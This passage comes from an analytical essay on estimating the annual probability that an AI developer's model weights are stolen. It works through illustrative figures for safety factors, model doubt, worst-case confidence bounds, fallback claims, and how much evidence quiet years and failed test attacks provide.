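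The developer could also meet the 0.4% requirement without becoming much safer. Suppose it fixes the weaknesses included in its risk model one by one until the modeled mean falls from 1.33% to 0.4%. If none of these fixes affects the theft routes the model missed, the missed risk is still 5.32% and the total is 5.7%. If the developer instead reached 0.4% with a measure that cut every route's risk by the same proportion, such as a strict limit on how much data can leave the servers, the total would fall to 2%. A regulator should therefore ask how a developer reduced its modeled risk before applying the old ratio to the new figure.

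#### The condition that theft models don't meet

The guidelines from Benjamin and colleagues apply only if the known risk comes from a full-scope model and is consistent with results from similar systems that have substantial operating experience. Their ratios don't apply to a model whose builders knowingly left out important sources of risk.

The example developer's model has two stages and leaves out physical break-ins. No similar system has a record of thefts to check the model against, so the developer can't meet the second half of the condition. The theft probability would be 6.65% if the model were about as good as a full Shuttle risk model. A theft model built from expert judgment may be closer in accuracy to the 1982 Shuttle estimate, which was too low by a factor of at least 80.

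Before applying the safety factor, the developer should at least check its risk model against a broad list, such as RAND's 38 ways to steal weights, and account for any missing routes. The factor then has to allow only for routes that nobody has listed and for listed ones that the experts underrate. If it also had to cover known routes that the model omits, such as break-ins, less of the margin would be left for surprises.

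### Why a theft model may miss more than a rocket model

#### Attackers look for the gap

A faulty rocket part fails at the same rate whether or not an analyst has listed it. But attackers may favor a route missing from the defender's risk model, because it is likely to be poorly defended.

Suppose there are ten routes to the example developer's weights and the model covers nine of them. A campaign through any of the nine has a 1% chance of success, as before. A campaign through the tenth has a 30% chance, because nobody is guarding it. With one campaign every two years, the theft probability depends on how often attackers find the tenth route:

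| Share of campaigns using the omitted route (invented) | Theft probability | Multiple of the modeled 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, as if attackers chose at random | 1.9% | 4 |
| 50% | 7.5% | 15 |
| 100% | 14% | 28 |

The same gap in the model would need a safety factor of about 4, which is within NASA's range, if attackers chose routes at random, and 28 if they all found the omitted route. The real figure could be anywhere in between, because a route the developer's own staff overlooked may also be hard for outsiders to find.

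#### Experts are too sure of themselves

Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow, which lowers the mean. Suppose that the example developer's experts give 90% ranges that contain the true value only 80% of the time. To be honest about their uncertainty, the developer would have to widen its distribution until 0.05% and 5%, now the 5th and 95th percentiles, became the 10th and 90th. The median would stay at 0.5%, but the mean would rise from 1.33% to about 2.5%, which is over the tolerance. (The exponential formula gives about 2.1%.)

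Benjamin and colleagues cite the organizational researchers Starbuck and Milliken, who argued that 24 successful Shuttle flights made NASA so confident that it kept fine-tuning the design until it failed. Several years without a known theft could make an AI developer overconfident in the same way.

NASA's ratios already cover listed risks whose probabilities were estimated too low. A developer that widens its distribution to account for overconfidence should therefore use a smaller safety factor, or it will correct for part of the same error twice.

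#### Developers choose the design that looks safest

Even unbiased estimates become too low if the developer uses them to choose between designs. Suppose it compares ten security designs, each with a true theft probability of 3%, which exceeds the tolerance. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, and about two-thirds of them fall between half and twice the true value (the error in the natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.7).

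The lowest of ten draws from a standard bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the middle. The lowest estimate is therefore typically about

3% × exp(−1.54 × 0.7) = 1.0%

The developer picks this design and reports a risk of half the tolerance, when the true risk is one and a half times the tolerance. A single design would have a 28% chance of passing by mistake. With ten designs to choose from, the chance that at least one passes is 96%.

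James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper in *Management Science*. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some of the paper's figures, which were wrong because of a simulation error. The corrected figures still show that the expected disappointment is smaller when the options truly differ more. If one design is much safer than the rest, it will usually have the lowest estimate because its risk really is the lowest.

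The same pattern suggests correcting each estimate by moving it towards the group average, and moving it further when the estimates are less reliable. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), by a statistician who independently published much the same result in 2007, reports that both papers do this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the individual values and their overall spread together. In the example, all ten designs are equally risky, so the correction should move the 1% estimate back to 3%. If the designs' true values varied as much as the errors do, the estimate should move halfway on a logarithmic scale, to about 1.7%.

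A simpler remedy is to have a new group of experts estimate the theft probability for the chosen design without telling them it was chosen. Their errors had no influence on the choice, so the selection doesn't bias the new estimate. It can still be too low if both groups overlook the same route to theft.

A safety factor of 5 would prevent most of these mistakes. It lowers the limit to 0.4%, which reduces the chance that any of the ten designs passes from 96% to about 2%. Space agencies also choose between designs, so the historical ratios may already include some of this effect. The developer therefore shouldn't automatically add a separate factor for it.

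### Inputs that overstate the risk

Wortman and Kee go further than Benjamin and colleagues and argue that quantitative risk analysis "unconditionally produces optimistic estimates", because a calculation can use only the information available at the time. It leaves out any way of failing that nobody has discovered, whatever its true probability, and this can only make the total too low.

This is convincing for omitted routes, but the whole estimate isn't necessarily too low, because the parts the model includes may be too high. Security teams have reasons to overestimate risk, since they may get the blame for a theft but not for being too cautious. A theft model might assume that every campaign uses the best tools available to its class of attacker, or that nobody notices an intruder between reaching the weights and copying them out. It might also treat several routes as independent alternatives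 when they all need the same stolen credential.

Such assumptions multiply, so if the example developer had doubled each of its three inputs to be safe, its result would be eight times too high and the realistic mean would be 0.17%. Multiplying that mean by a safety factor of 5 gives 0.83%, which meets the tolerance. Applying the same factor to the developer's official figures gives 6.65%, which does not.

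A factor based on past underestimates should therefore apply only to a risk model that uses best estimates. The developer can ask its experts for their best guesses and ranges, record any deliberate pessimism separately, and remove it before applying the factor. It should not assume that pessimistic inputs make up for missing theft routes, because the two errors may not be similar in size. Too large a factor also does harm, for example by leading to security spending that would do more good elsewhere.

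### How to measure the factor for security estimates

Wortman and Kee believe that nobody can put a number on undiscovered failures. Benjamin and colleagues agree that risk models are poor at finding them, but use the historical record to estimate how much risk such failures usually add. This works if the new system resembles the old ones, but an AI company defending its weights against spies has little in common with a rocket program. A record of security estimates would be a much better basis for the factor.

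Collecting one would be simple in principle. An insurer or regulator could ask many companies for their estimated probability of a serious breach in the coming year, add up the estimates, and compare the total with the number of breaches. Suppose 200 companies each estimate 1%, for an expected total of two breaches, and ten of them have a breach. The estimates were too low by a factor of 5, with a 95% range from about 2.4 to 9. This factor would be more precise than the one from the reactor record, and collecting the data would take only one year.

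This range would hold only if the breaches were independent. If a flaw in one shared product caused six of the ten, the evidence would be much weaker. Undetected breaches would make the factor too small, especially for the most skilled attackers. Most breaches are also far easier than stealing a model's full weights, so the measured factor would apply to theft only if experts misjudge hard attacks about as badly as ordinary ones. A regulator could test this by recording separate estimates for each stage of an attack, because many intruders get through the early stages even if very few reach the last.

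## Allowing for the chance that the model is wrong

A safety factor treats the missed risk as a multiple of the modeled risk, which makes sense if the theft model is broadly right but incomplete. But if the developer has lost track of where copies of its weights are, a modeled theft probability of 0.1% is no more informative than one of 1%, and multiplying either by 5 doesn't help. Another way to allow for error is to estimate the chance that the theft model has failed this badly and the chance of theft if it has, then include that risk in the total.

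### Adding the risk that the argument fails

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed this method for catastrophes that scientists consider extremely unlikely, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. They point out that a risk report gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. Let X be the event, and let A mean that the argument is sound. X can happen with A true or with A false, and these cases don't overlap, so their probabilities add up:

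P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance that X and A are both true is the chance of A times the chance of X given A. Treating the other term the same way gives

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical line means "given". For weight theft, this becomes

theft probability = P(theft if the model is sound) × P(sound) + P(theft if not) × P(not sound)

The last factor is the *model doubt*, the probability that the model or the argument behind it is seriously wrong.

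Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues give its argument a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens adds just under one in a billion, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Refining the report's estimate to one in a trillion would hardly change the total. Even a proof that the catastrophe is impossible would leave some risk, because the proof might contain a mistake.

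Every model is a simplification, so "sound" here means good enough for the purpose. Ord and colleagues distinguish failures of theory, of the model and of calculation. In a theft model, the theory might be that attackers come in separate campaigns, the model would be the list of routes and stages, and the calculation would be the simulation. Experts can get the theory right but the model wrong, as the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test did in 1954. They understood the physics but left out the contribution of lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

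### Ten percent doubt about the example developer's model

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the example developer's theft model is seriously wrong, and that the chance of theft in a year is 20% if it is. (Both figures are invented.) The theft probability is then

1.33% × 0.9 + 20% × 0.1 = 1.2% + 2.0% = 3.2%

The developer fails. To pass, it would need the model doubt *d* to satisfy 1.33% × (1 − *d*) + 20% × *d* ≤ 2%, so *d* could be at most 3.6%.

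The 20% is less extreme than it may look. At one campaign every two years, it means that almost half of the campaigns succeed. If all of them did, the theft probability would be 39%, and it could be higher still if the model were also wrong about the number of campaigns. The result depends heavily on this input:

| Chance of theft if the model is wrong (invented) | Total at 1% doubt | Total at 5% doubt | Total at 10% doubt | Highest doubt for a pass |
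|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 18% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 3.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| 100% | 2.3% | 6.3% | 11% | 0.7% |

If there is a 10% chance that the risk model is wrong, and a 20% chance of theft if it is, that case alone uses up the whole 2% tolerance. The developer could cut its modeled risk to zero and still have no margin left. It would gain more from checking the risk model, or from defenses that work even if the risk model is wrong, than from closing theft routes already included in it.

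The average over the experts' two rival models used the same formula, but someone had written down both of those models, whereas model doubt covers failures that nobody has modeled. Model doubt and the safety factor can both cover unlisted routes. If a developer has already multiplied its mean to allow for those routes, its model doubt should include only other failures, such as mistakes in the calculation.

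### Whether errors could just as well lower the risk

A flawed model might overstate the risk. Ord and colleagues accept this objection for risks in general, but argue that it fails for the extremely small probabilities they have in mind. If the reported probability is one in a billion, practically any other value is higher, so doubt about the report can only raise the estimate.

This answer is weaker at 1.33%, because the true theft probability could easily be 0.1%, for example if attackers are much less interested in the developer than its experts believe. Here, doubt about the model raises the total only if the theft probability, averaged over all the ways the model could be wrong, is above 1.33%.

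That average will often be higher, though, because a low probability has more room to rise than to fall. With a 10% chance that the model is wrong, the total drops only from 1.33% to 1.2% if a wrong model means no theft, but rises to 11% if it means certain theft. Suppose a wrong model is equally likely to be 15 times too low or 15 times too high, making the true value either 20% or 0.09%. The average of these is 10%, and the total is 2.2%, so the developer still fails, but narrowly. It would pass if a wrong model were less than about 40% likely to be too low.

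The earlier result of 3.2% therefore assumes that the whole 10% is the chance of errors that make the model underestimate the risk. An expert asked for the chance that "the model is wrong" may also count harmless errors, so the developer should ask for the chance that the model is wrong and the risk is much higher than it estimates.

Ord and colleagues also say that their method matters less for moderate probabilities, because an error term that doubles a risk of 0.001% raises a risk of 10% only to 10.001%. The error term in the theft example is much larger, at 2 percentage points, and exceeds the modeled risk.

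### The worst case behind a single statement of confidence

The formula needs the probability of theft if the model is wrong, which the developer may be unwilling to give. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out what follows if an expert will state only that they are 1 − *x* confident that *p* is at most *y*. In the paper, *p* is the probability that a safety system fails when needed, but it can also be the probability of theft.

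Many distributions fit this statement, and the worst of them is the one with the highest mean. A share 1 − *x* of the expert's belief lies between 0 and *y*, and raises the mean most if it all sits at *y*. The remaining share *x* lies above *y*, and raises the mean most if it all sits at 1, where theft is certain. The mean is then

(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*

The example developer is 95% confident that its theft probability is at most 5%, so *x* and *y* are both 0.05 and the worst-case mean is 9.75%. In that case, 950 of its thousand versions of the theft model would have a theft probability of exactly 5%, and in the other 50 the thief would be certain to succeed.

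| Statement | Worst-case mean | Verdict at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confident of at most 5% | 9.75% | Fail |
| 99% confident of at most 5% | 5.95% | Fail |
| 95% confident of at most 1% | 5.95% | Fail |
| 95% confident that theft is impossible | 5% | Fail |
| 99% confident of at most 1% | 1.99% | Pass |

The doubt *x* and the bound *y* play the same role in the formula, so the worst-case mean is never lower than the doubt. At 95% confidence the doubt is 5%, so the worst-case mean can't meet a 2% tolerance, however low the bound. At 99% confidence, a bound of 1% is just low enough to meet it.

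The example developer is far from that, because its distribution gives only 69% confidence that the theft probability is below 1%. Quoting a different percentile doesn't help much, because the best single statement it can make, about 96% confidence that the probability is below 5.8%, still gives a worst case of 9.6%. If it states its median as well as its 95th percentile, the worst case falls to 7.5%, of which 5 points come from the last 50 versions.

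Bishop and colleagues themselves consider the bound too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior belief alone. They recommend combining it with a record of operation without failures, which rules out the most extreme possibilities. The worst case then depends on what the analyst wants to bound. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that the worst-case distribution for the mean gives overly optimistic results when it is reused to bound something else, such as confidence that a failure rate is below a limit. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived separate worst cases for the probability that software will run without failure.

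Even without such evidence, the bound is a useful check on people who claim to be cautious. Someone who knew only the developer's 95% bound of 5% couldn't rule out a theft probability of almost 10%, even though that 5% sounds conservative next to the developer's mean of 1.33%.

### How Sizewell B relaxed its claim

Engineers have often dealt with doubts about a model informally, by making a strong claim and then relying on a weaker one. Bishop and colleagues describe a case from the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor in England whose primary protection system depended on software. The original requirement was that the system fail at most once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence.

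The plant also had a simpler, hardware-based secondary protection system. A review of the whole safety argument found that the plant would still be safe enough if the software failed once in 1,000 times, partly because the secondary system was more reliable than the earlier argument had required. The regulators accepted this weaker claim based on how the developers had built the software and on extensive analysis of its code. After the reactor received its license, tests under realistic conditions supported the 1 in 1,000 claim with high confidence.

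Part of the reasoning at the time seems to have been that experts were fairly sure of 1 in 10,000, so they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as true. By the formula above, that requires 99.91% confidence in the 1 in 10,000 figure if the experts state nothing else about the probability. At 99% confidence, the worst-case mean is about 1%, ten times the 1 in 1,000 figure. Nobody recorded how confident the experts were, so it is impossible to tell whether the step was justified at the time. A government study group later discussed a principle of being "as confident as reasonably practicable", to match the British rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Regulators had not adopted the confidence principle by 2011.

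A weaker claim for Sizewell B's software was acceptable because something else could make up the difference. A developer that can't support its 2% figure and wants to claim 5% instead would have to show that another defense, which its theft model had not relied on, brings the total theft probability back under the tolerance.

### Fallback claims

The worst case is so high because it assumes certain theft whenever the main claim is false. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, replace that assumption with a fallback claim: even if the main claim is wrong, the probability is no worse than *q*. The worst-case mean becomes

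(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × *q*

In their example, the designers of a system are 99% confident that it fails at most once in a billion uses, and certain that it fails at most once in a thousand. The probability of failure per use is then at most about 1 in 100,000. This bound is 10,000 times higher than one in a billion, but 1,000 times lower than the 1% bound that would follow without the one-in-a-thousand limit.

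If the example developer could defend a fallback of 20%, its 95% confidence in a theft probability of at most 5% would give 4.75% + 1%, or 5.75%, instead of 9.75%. It would still fail, because the 4.75% from the main claim alone exceeds the tolerance. A fallback helps much more when the main claim is stronger. With the same fallback, 95% confidence in a theft probability of at most 1% gives 1.95%, which passes. Without the fallback, the developer would need 99% confidence in that 1% limit to pass.

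The fallback should rest on different facts from the main claim. For example, the developer might strictly limit how much data can leave its servers. Suppose the developer can show that this limit would stop four out of five attackers, even those who used a route nobody had listed, and that no more than one serious campaign a year is plausible. The theft probability would then be at most 18%, whatever else was wrong with the theft model.

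The developer may be unsure of the fallback too. Bishop and colleagues allow a chain of claims, each with a probability of being true if the one before it is false. If the developer is 95% confident of 1%, and would be 90% confident of 20% if that were wrong, the bound is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 0.9 × 20% + 0.05 × 0.1 × 100% = 2.35%

and the developer fails. It needs about 99% confidence in the fallback to pass.

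Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, notes that safety analyses often already contain material for such claims. This material seems superfluous if the main claim is certain, but he thinks regulators are right to like seeing it, because it limits the risk early in a system's life. In his example, if 90% of newly certified airliner models crash at most once in 10 million flights but the other 10% crash once in 100, a passenger who knows nothing more faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight. A better argument for the 1-in-10-million figure would not reduce that risk unless it was also less likely to be wrong.

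### A second, independent argument

A developer can also reduce the model doubt by adding a second argument for the same conclusion. If the two arguments fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is the product of their doubts. Suppose the example developer has 10% doubt about its theft model, and a separate team uses other methods to support the same 1.33%, with 20% doubt. The combined doubt is 2%. Using a 20% theft probability if both arguments are wrong, the overall theft probability is 0.98 × 1.33% + 0.02 × 20% = 1.7%, which meets the tolerance.

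Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, for layering its arguments so that each covers some of the risk left by the one before. The first argument was that any black holes the machine made would evaporate. The second was that black holes that somehow survived would probably keep an electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. If that failed too, observations of dense stars showed that a black hole would need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet.

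Arguments about the same system are seldom fully independent. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) modeled a safety system supported by both testing and a logical proof. The proof compares the software with its specification, and the testers may rely on the same specification to recognize a failure, so an error in the specification can undermine both arguments. In one plausible case, adding the proof cut the doubt to a third. If the example developer's doubt fell by the same proportion, from 10% to 3.3%, its theft probability would be 1.95%, which barely meets the tolerance.

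Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which a second argument that fully supported a claim lowered overall confidence in it. This could happen in security if testers report no weaknesses in a large network. Their report supports the developer's claim, but it may also suggest that they were working from an incomplete list of servers. If the theft model used the same list, the developer has a new reason to doubt both the report and the model.

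*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) shows how to include doubt about independence. If an assessor has 95% confidence in one argument and 90% in another, and the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. If the assessor is only 90% sure that the arguments are different enough, the paper multiplies 99.5% by 90% to get 89.5%. This seems too low, since the first argument alone gave 95%. The paper also shows that when one argument adds nothing to the other, the combined confidence equals the higher of the two. Using 95% for the 10% chance that the arguments are not different enough brings the total to about 99%.

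### Where a figure for model doubt could come from

The formula needs figures for how often safety claims have been wrong, and how badly. As with the safety factor, the best source would be a record of past claims. Bishop and colleagues recommend that companies and regulators study both figures. Strigini plans to analyze airworthiness directives, which require airlines to fix unsafe aircraft. Each one may show that an earlier safety claim was mistaken. Nobody has a comparable record for theft models.

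The error rate in published science gives a rough floor for model doubt. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. The true error rate is higher because many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. A theft model that a company builds for its own use has few readers, so a model doubt below 1% is hard to justify. The example developer meets the tolerance only if its model doubt is below 3.6%, which leaves a narrow range.

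An analyst can also estimate the chance of a mistake by counting the calculations in the model. Ord and colleagues consider one in a thousand a reasonable estimate for each simple calculation, given how often hospital staff get drug doses wrong. At that rate, a theft model with 50 such calculations would have a 4.9% chance of containing at least one mistake. This figure is not itself the model doubt, because many mistakes would be too small to matter. A second team can remove much of the risk by repeating the calculation, but expert checking can still miss mistakes. A safety analysis for another accelerator, the RHIC in New York, stood for five years before two outside researchers noticed a gap in its reasoning.

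#### Adding up doubts in a safety case

A developer may have a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their frameworks. Assessors can estimate their confidence in each part of the argument and combine these estimates to judge how much to doubt the whole.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies this to part of an argument that an AI model could not help anyone carry out serious cyberattacks. That part has only seven components, but all of them must hold, so 95% confidence in the whole requires 99.3% confidence in each. The example developer, which can allow only 3.6% doubt, would need about 99.5% confidence in each of seven components. Barrett and colleagues expect such figures to be very hard to reach,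 and even harder for a complete safety case.

The calculation comes from an earlier version of Bloomfield and Rushby's method, which multiplied the confidence in all the parts of an argument or added up the doubts about them. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either for general use, because confidence in a large argument always comes out very low. They now choose the formula according to how the parts relate. If the parts deal with separate hazards, for instance, overall confidence is an average weighted by each hazard's share of the concern, so 95% confidence in every part gives 95% overall.

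For theft, such an average could mislead. Nineteen well-defended routes and one open one would get a high average score, but attackers look for the open one. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that an argument with such a weak part should never reach the calculation. In their method, set out in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), assessors must first be satisfied that the argument is logically sound and that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. The calculation then covers only the remaining uncertainty. This is sensible, but the method doesn't help if a route is missing from the developer's list and nobody knows it.

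Barrett and colleagues used a panel of experts simulated by language models to estimate the chance that each of eight objections to the cyberattack argument was valid. The estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of the objections and 19% for the eighth. Ten repetitions gave similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. The estimates are therefore reproducible, but all ten repetitions could share the same error.

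#### Separating doubt from ignorance

A single figure of 10% doesn't show whether it reflects a good deal of evidence or very little. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, keep these apart by splitting an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* pieces of evidence for a claim and *s* against it, the usual formulas are

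belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Half of the uncertainty then normally counts towards the claim. Suppose, again with invented figures, that reviewers have examined 18 theft models similar to the example developer's and found one seriously wrong. Belief in the developer's model is 0.85, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.10, so the model doubt is 0.05 plus half of 0.10, or 10%. If they had examined 198 and found 19 seriously wrong, the doubt would still be 10%, but the uncertainty would be only 0.01.

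The theft probability is 3.2% in both cases, because the formula uses only the 10%. But the number of past reviews affects how many more the developer would need to pass. With 18 reviews, another 40 that found no serious errors would cut the doubt to 3.3%, and the developer would pass. With 198, it would need more than 350 additional ones that found no serious errors. With no reviews, the formulas give a doubt of 50%, which reflects only an assumption.

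### Whether model doubt is just another guess

Critics object that these methods turn guesses into precise-looking numbers. In the NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) knew of little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. A technique's proponents usually present one example with a plausible answer instead of running an experiment or checking its results against history.

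Graydon and Holloway varied those examples and got answers that made no sense. In one method, confidence that a system was safe depended partly on confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When they cut confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. If an analyst used such a method for theft, the result would barely change even if the list of attack routes was almost certainly incomplete. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by confidence in the list instead, which gives 89.9% in the first case and practically zero in the second. This fixes the example, but it doesn't show that assessors can estimate the inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that few practitioners in surveys and interviews have shown much enthusiasm for such numbers.

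Leaving out doubt about the model is still a guess, because it sets that doubt at zero. Ord and colleagues add that a crude figure can be good enough. Even if there is a 90% chance that their own method is mistaken, the remaining 10% chance that it is right raises a one in a billion risk to about one in 10 million. The theft example is less clear-cut, because the correction multiplies the mean by only 2.4. A decision-maker who gave the correction a 30% chance of being right, and otherwise kept to 1.33%, would get 1.9% and pass the developer, but one who gave it a 40% chance would get 2.1% and fail the developer.

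A developer that wants to pass may also underestimate its model doubt. To counter this, Barrett and colleagues recommend appointing challengers to find flaws, first inside the company and then outside it. An external review of one missile defense system, for example, found a risk of accidental launch. Ord and colleagues similarly suggest a "blue" team that makes the estimate and a "red" team that attacks it. The red team could also estimate the model doubt, since it has less reason to understate it.

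Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make a more basic criticism of AI safety cases. In older industries, a safety case starts with the first design decisions and continues until the system is retired. AI safety cases are mostly arguments, made once a model is finished, that tests have found nothing dangerous. Some also leave out the reasoning that should connect the evidence to the claim, as Feakins and colleagues found with a claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. They also note that safety and security cases have historically been separate fields, so methods that work for reactor safety may not work for theft.

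A theft model that a developer builds just before releasing an AI model has the same weakness. The developer has to reconstruct why the defenses look as they do, and it has little time to change anything if the result is bad. If it had started the theft model when it designed its servers, it could have recorded its assumptions, such as where copies of the weights may exist, as it made them, and reviewers could have checked them one at a time. Their findings would be a better basis for estimating the chance that the theft model is wrong than a single judgment at the end.

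## What security tests and years without a theft can show

The example developer can reduce its model doubt by having people examine the theft model. It can also look at how its defenses perform, by commissioning test attacks and counting the years in which nobody steals the weights. At best, this evidence consists of failed test attacks and years without a theft, and it takes a great many of those to support a 2% tolerance.

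### How many non-events make a bound

Suppose that *n* independent trials each have the same chance *p* of ending in a theft. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher *p* is, the luckier a clean record would be. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

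| Trials without a theft | 95% upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 149 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

If each trial is one year at one developer, five years without a theft show only that the yearly probability is at most 45%. Lowering that bound to 2% takes 149 developer-years without a theft. Ten developers could accumulate these in 15 years, but the bound would then apply to their average, and a badly defended developer's probability could be far higher. One theft raises the requirement to 236 developer-years, so the requirement depends on whether the record includes the irreversible leak that RAND counted.

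*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* explains that 95% confidence in a bound means that if the true probability were above it, the chance of such a clean record would be at most 5%. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the probability is below the bound. That chance also depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. The paper uses self-driving cars as an example. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013, so a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without one to show, at 95% confidence, that it is as safe.

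Test attacks are faster, because the developer doesn't have to wait two years for the next campaign. They provide evidence about *s*, the chance that a campaign succeeds, while λ still has to come from judgment. With λ at 0.5, the theft probability is at most 2% if

1 − exp(−0.5 × *s*) ≤ 0.02, so *s* ≤ 4.04%

By the formula above, showing this takes 73 test attacks that all fail. A developer that commissioned one every three months would need more than 18 years. If serious campaigns came twice a year instead of once every two years, the developer would need 296 test attacks, all failing.

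When a test attack succeeds, the developer can fix the weakness and restart the count from zero. Salako recounts an argument by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the whole record, including the success, and assume the repair changed nothing. Under that rule, the developer would need 116 attacks with only one success.

### Why real tests show less

The calculation assumes that the 73 attacks are independent, cover every route and are as good as real ones, and few testing programs come close to meeting these conditions.

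Attacks by the same team with the same tools are related. If the 73 attacks were really seven different approaches, each repeated about ten times with the same result, the bound on *s* would be 35% instead of 4%. Hiring several teams helps, but probably less than it seems to. When separate teams write programs for the same task, the programs tend to fail on the same inputs even if the teams work independently, because some inputs are harder than others (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*). Test teams will similarly tend to give up on the same hard routes.

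Tests also give no information about untested routes. If one campaign in ten uses an untested route with a 30% chance of success, as in the earlier example, that route adds 3 percentage points to *s*. To keep *s* within 4%, the other routes can then add only about 1 point, and showing this takes 258 failed attacks. If half of all campaigns used the untested route, *s* would be at least 15%, and no number of tests on other routes could show it to be 4% or lower.

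Littlewood and Strigini's work on software shows why rare weaknesses are a bigger problem for security than for ordinary use. Testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures. The remaining faults take longer and longer to find, and in data from some large systems, about a third of all faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. Ordinary users can tolerate a fault that rare, but an attacker who learns of it can trigger it the same day.

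Testers may also be less capable than the attackers in question. If a commercial test team fails against level 3 defenses, roughly the level Faisal reports for OpenAI and Anthropic, that is little evidence that a state would fail. The developer needs 147 failed tests if real attackers are twice as likely to succeed as the testers, and 370 if they are five times as likely. Nobody has measured this ratio for weight theft.

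A developer can partly make up for weak testers by giving them an advantage, such as an employee's password or a map of the network. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) shows when success in one setting can count as evidence for another. A stress test qualifies if each type of challenge is as hard as in real use and the harder types come up more often. The result then errs on the safe side by overstating the failure rate in real use. However, the testers may have misjudged which challenges are hard. Giving them a password, for instance, doesn't help if the real danger is a supplier's software.

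Old evidence also loses value when the system changes, and AI developers change their models, servers and staff all the time. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* calculates the effect for a car whose first version has driven 69 million miles without a fatal accident, enough to support the safety claim in that example. If engineers are 99% confident that a new version is at least as safe, it needs another 19 million miles to support the same claim, but if they are only 80% confident, it needs 170 million, far more than the first version needed. A developer that rebuilds its network therefore has to estimate how confident it is that the new network is at least as secure as the old one.

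Near misses such as detected intrusions are more common than thefts, but a fall in their number is not reliable evidence of safety. The same paper warns against judging self-driving cars by a fall in how often human drivers take over. That number also depends on how alert the driver is, and a company can lower it without making the car safer. Intrusion counts depend on monitoring in the same way. A falling trend also doesn't show whether the latest change made things worse. Near misses are still useful for finding weaknesses.

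### Updating the model doubt on quiet years

A Bayesian calculation starts from what the developer knew beforehand, which the zero-event bound leaves out, and adjusts it. The example developer gives its theft model a 10% chance of being seriously wrong, with a yearly theft probability of 1.33% if the model is right and 20% if it is wrong. The overall yearly probability is therefore 3.2%.

A year without a theft is more likely if the model is right (98.67%) than if it is wrong (80%), so each quiet year shifts belief towards the model. After five:

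- The chance of five quiet years if the model is wrong is 0.8^5, or 0.328. Multiplying by the 10% doubt gives 0.033.
- The chance if the model is right is 0.9867^5, or 0.935. Multiplying by 90% gives 0.842.
- The new doubt is 0.033 / (0.033 + 0.842), or 3.7%.

The total theft probability is then 3.7% × 20% + 96.3% × 1.33% = 2.03%, slightly above the developer's tolerance. A sixth year without a theft lowers the total to 1.9%, which meets the tolerance.

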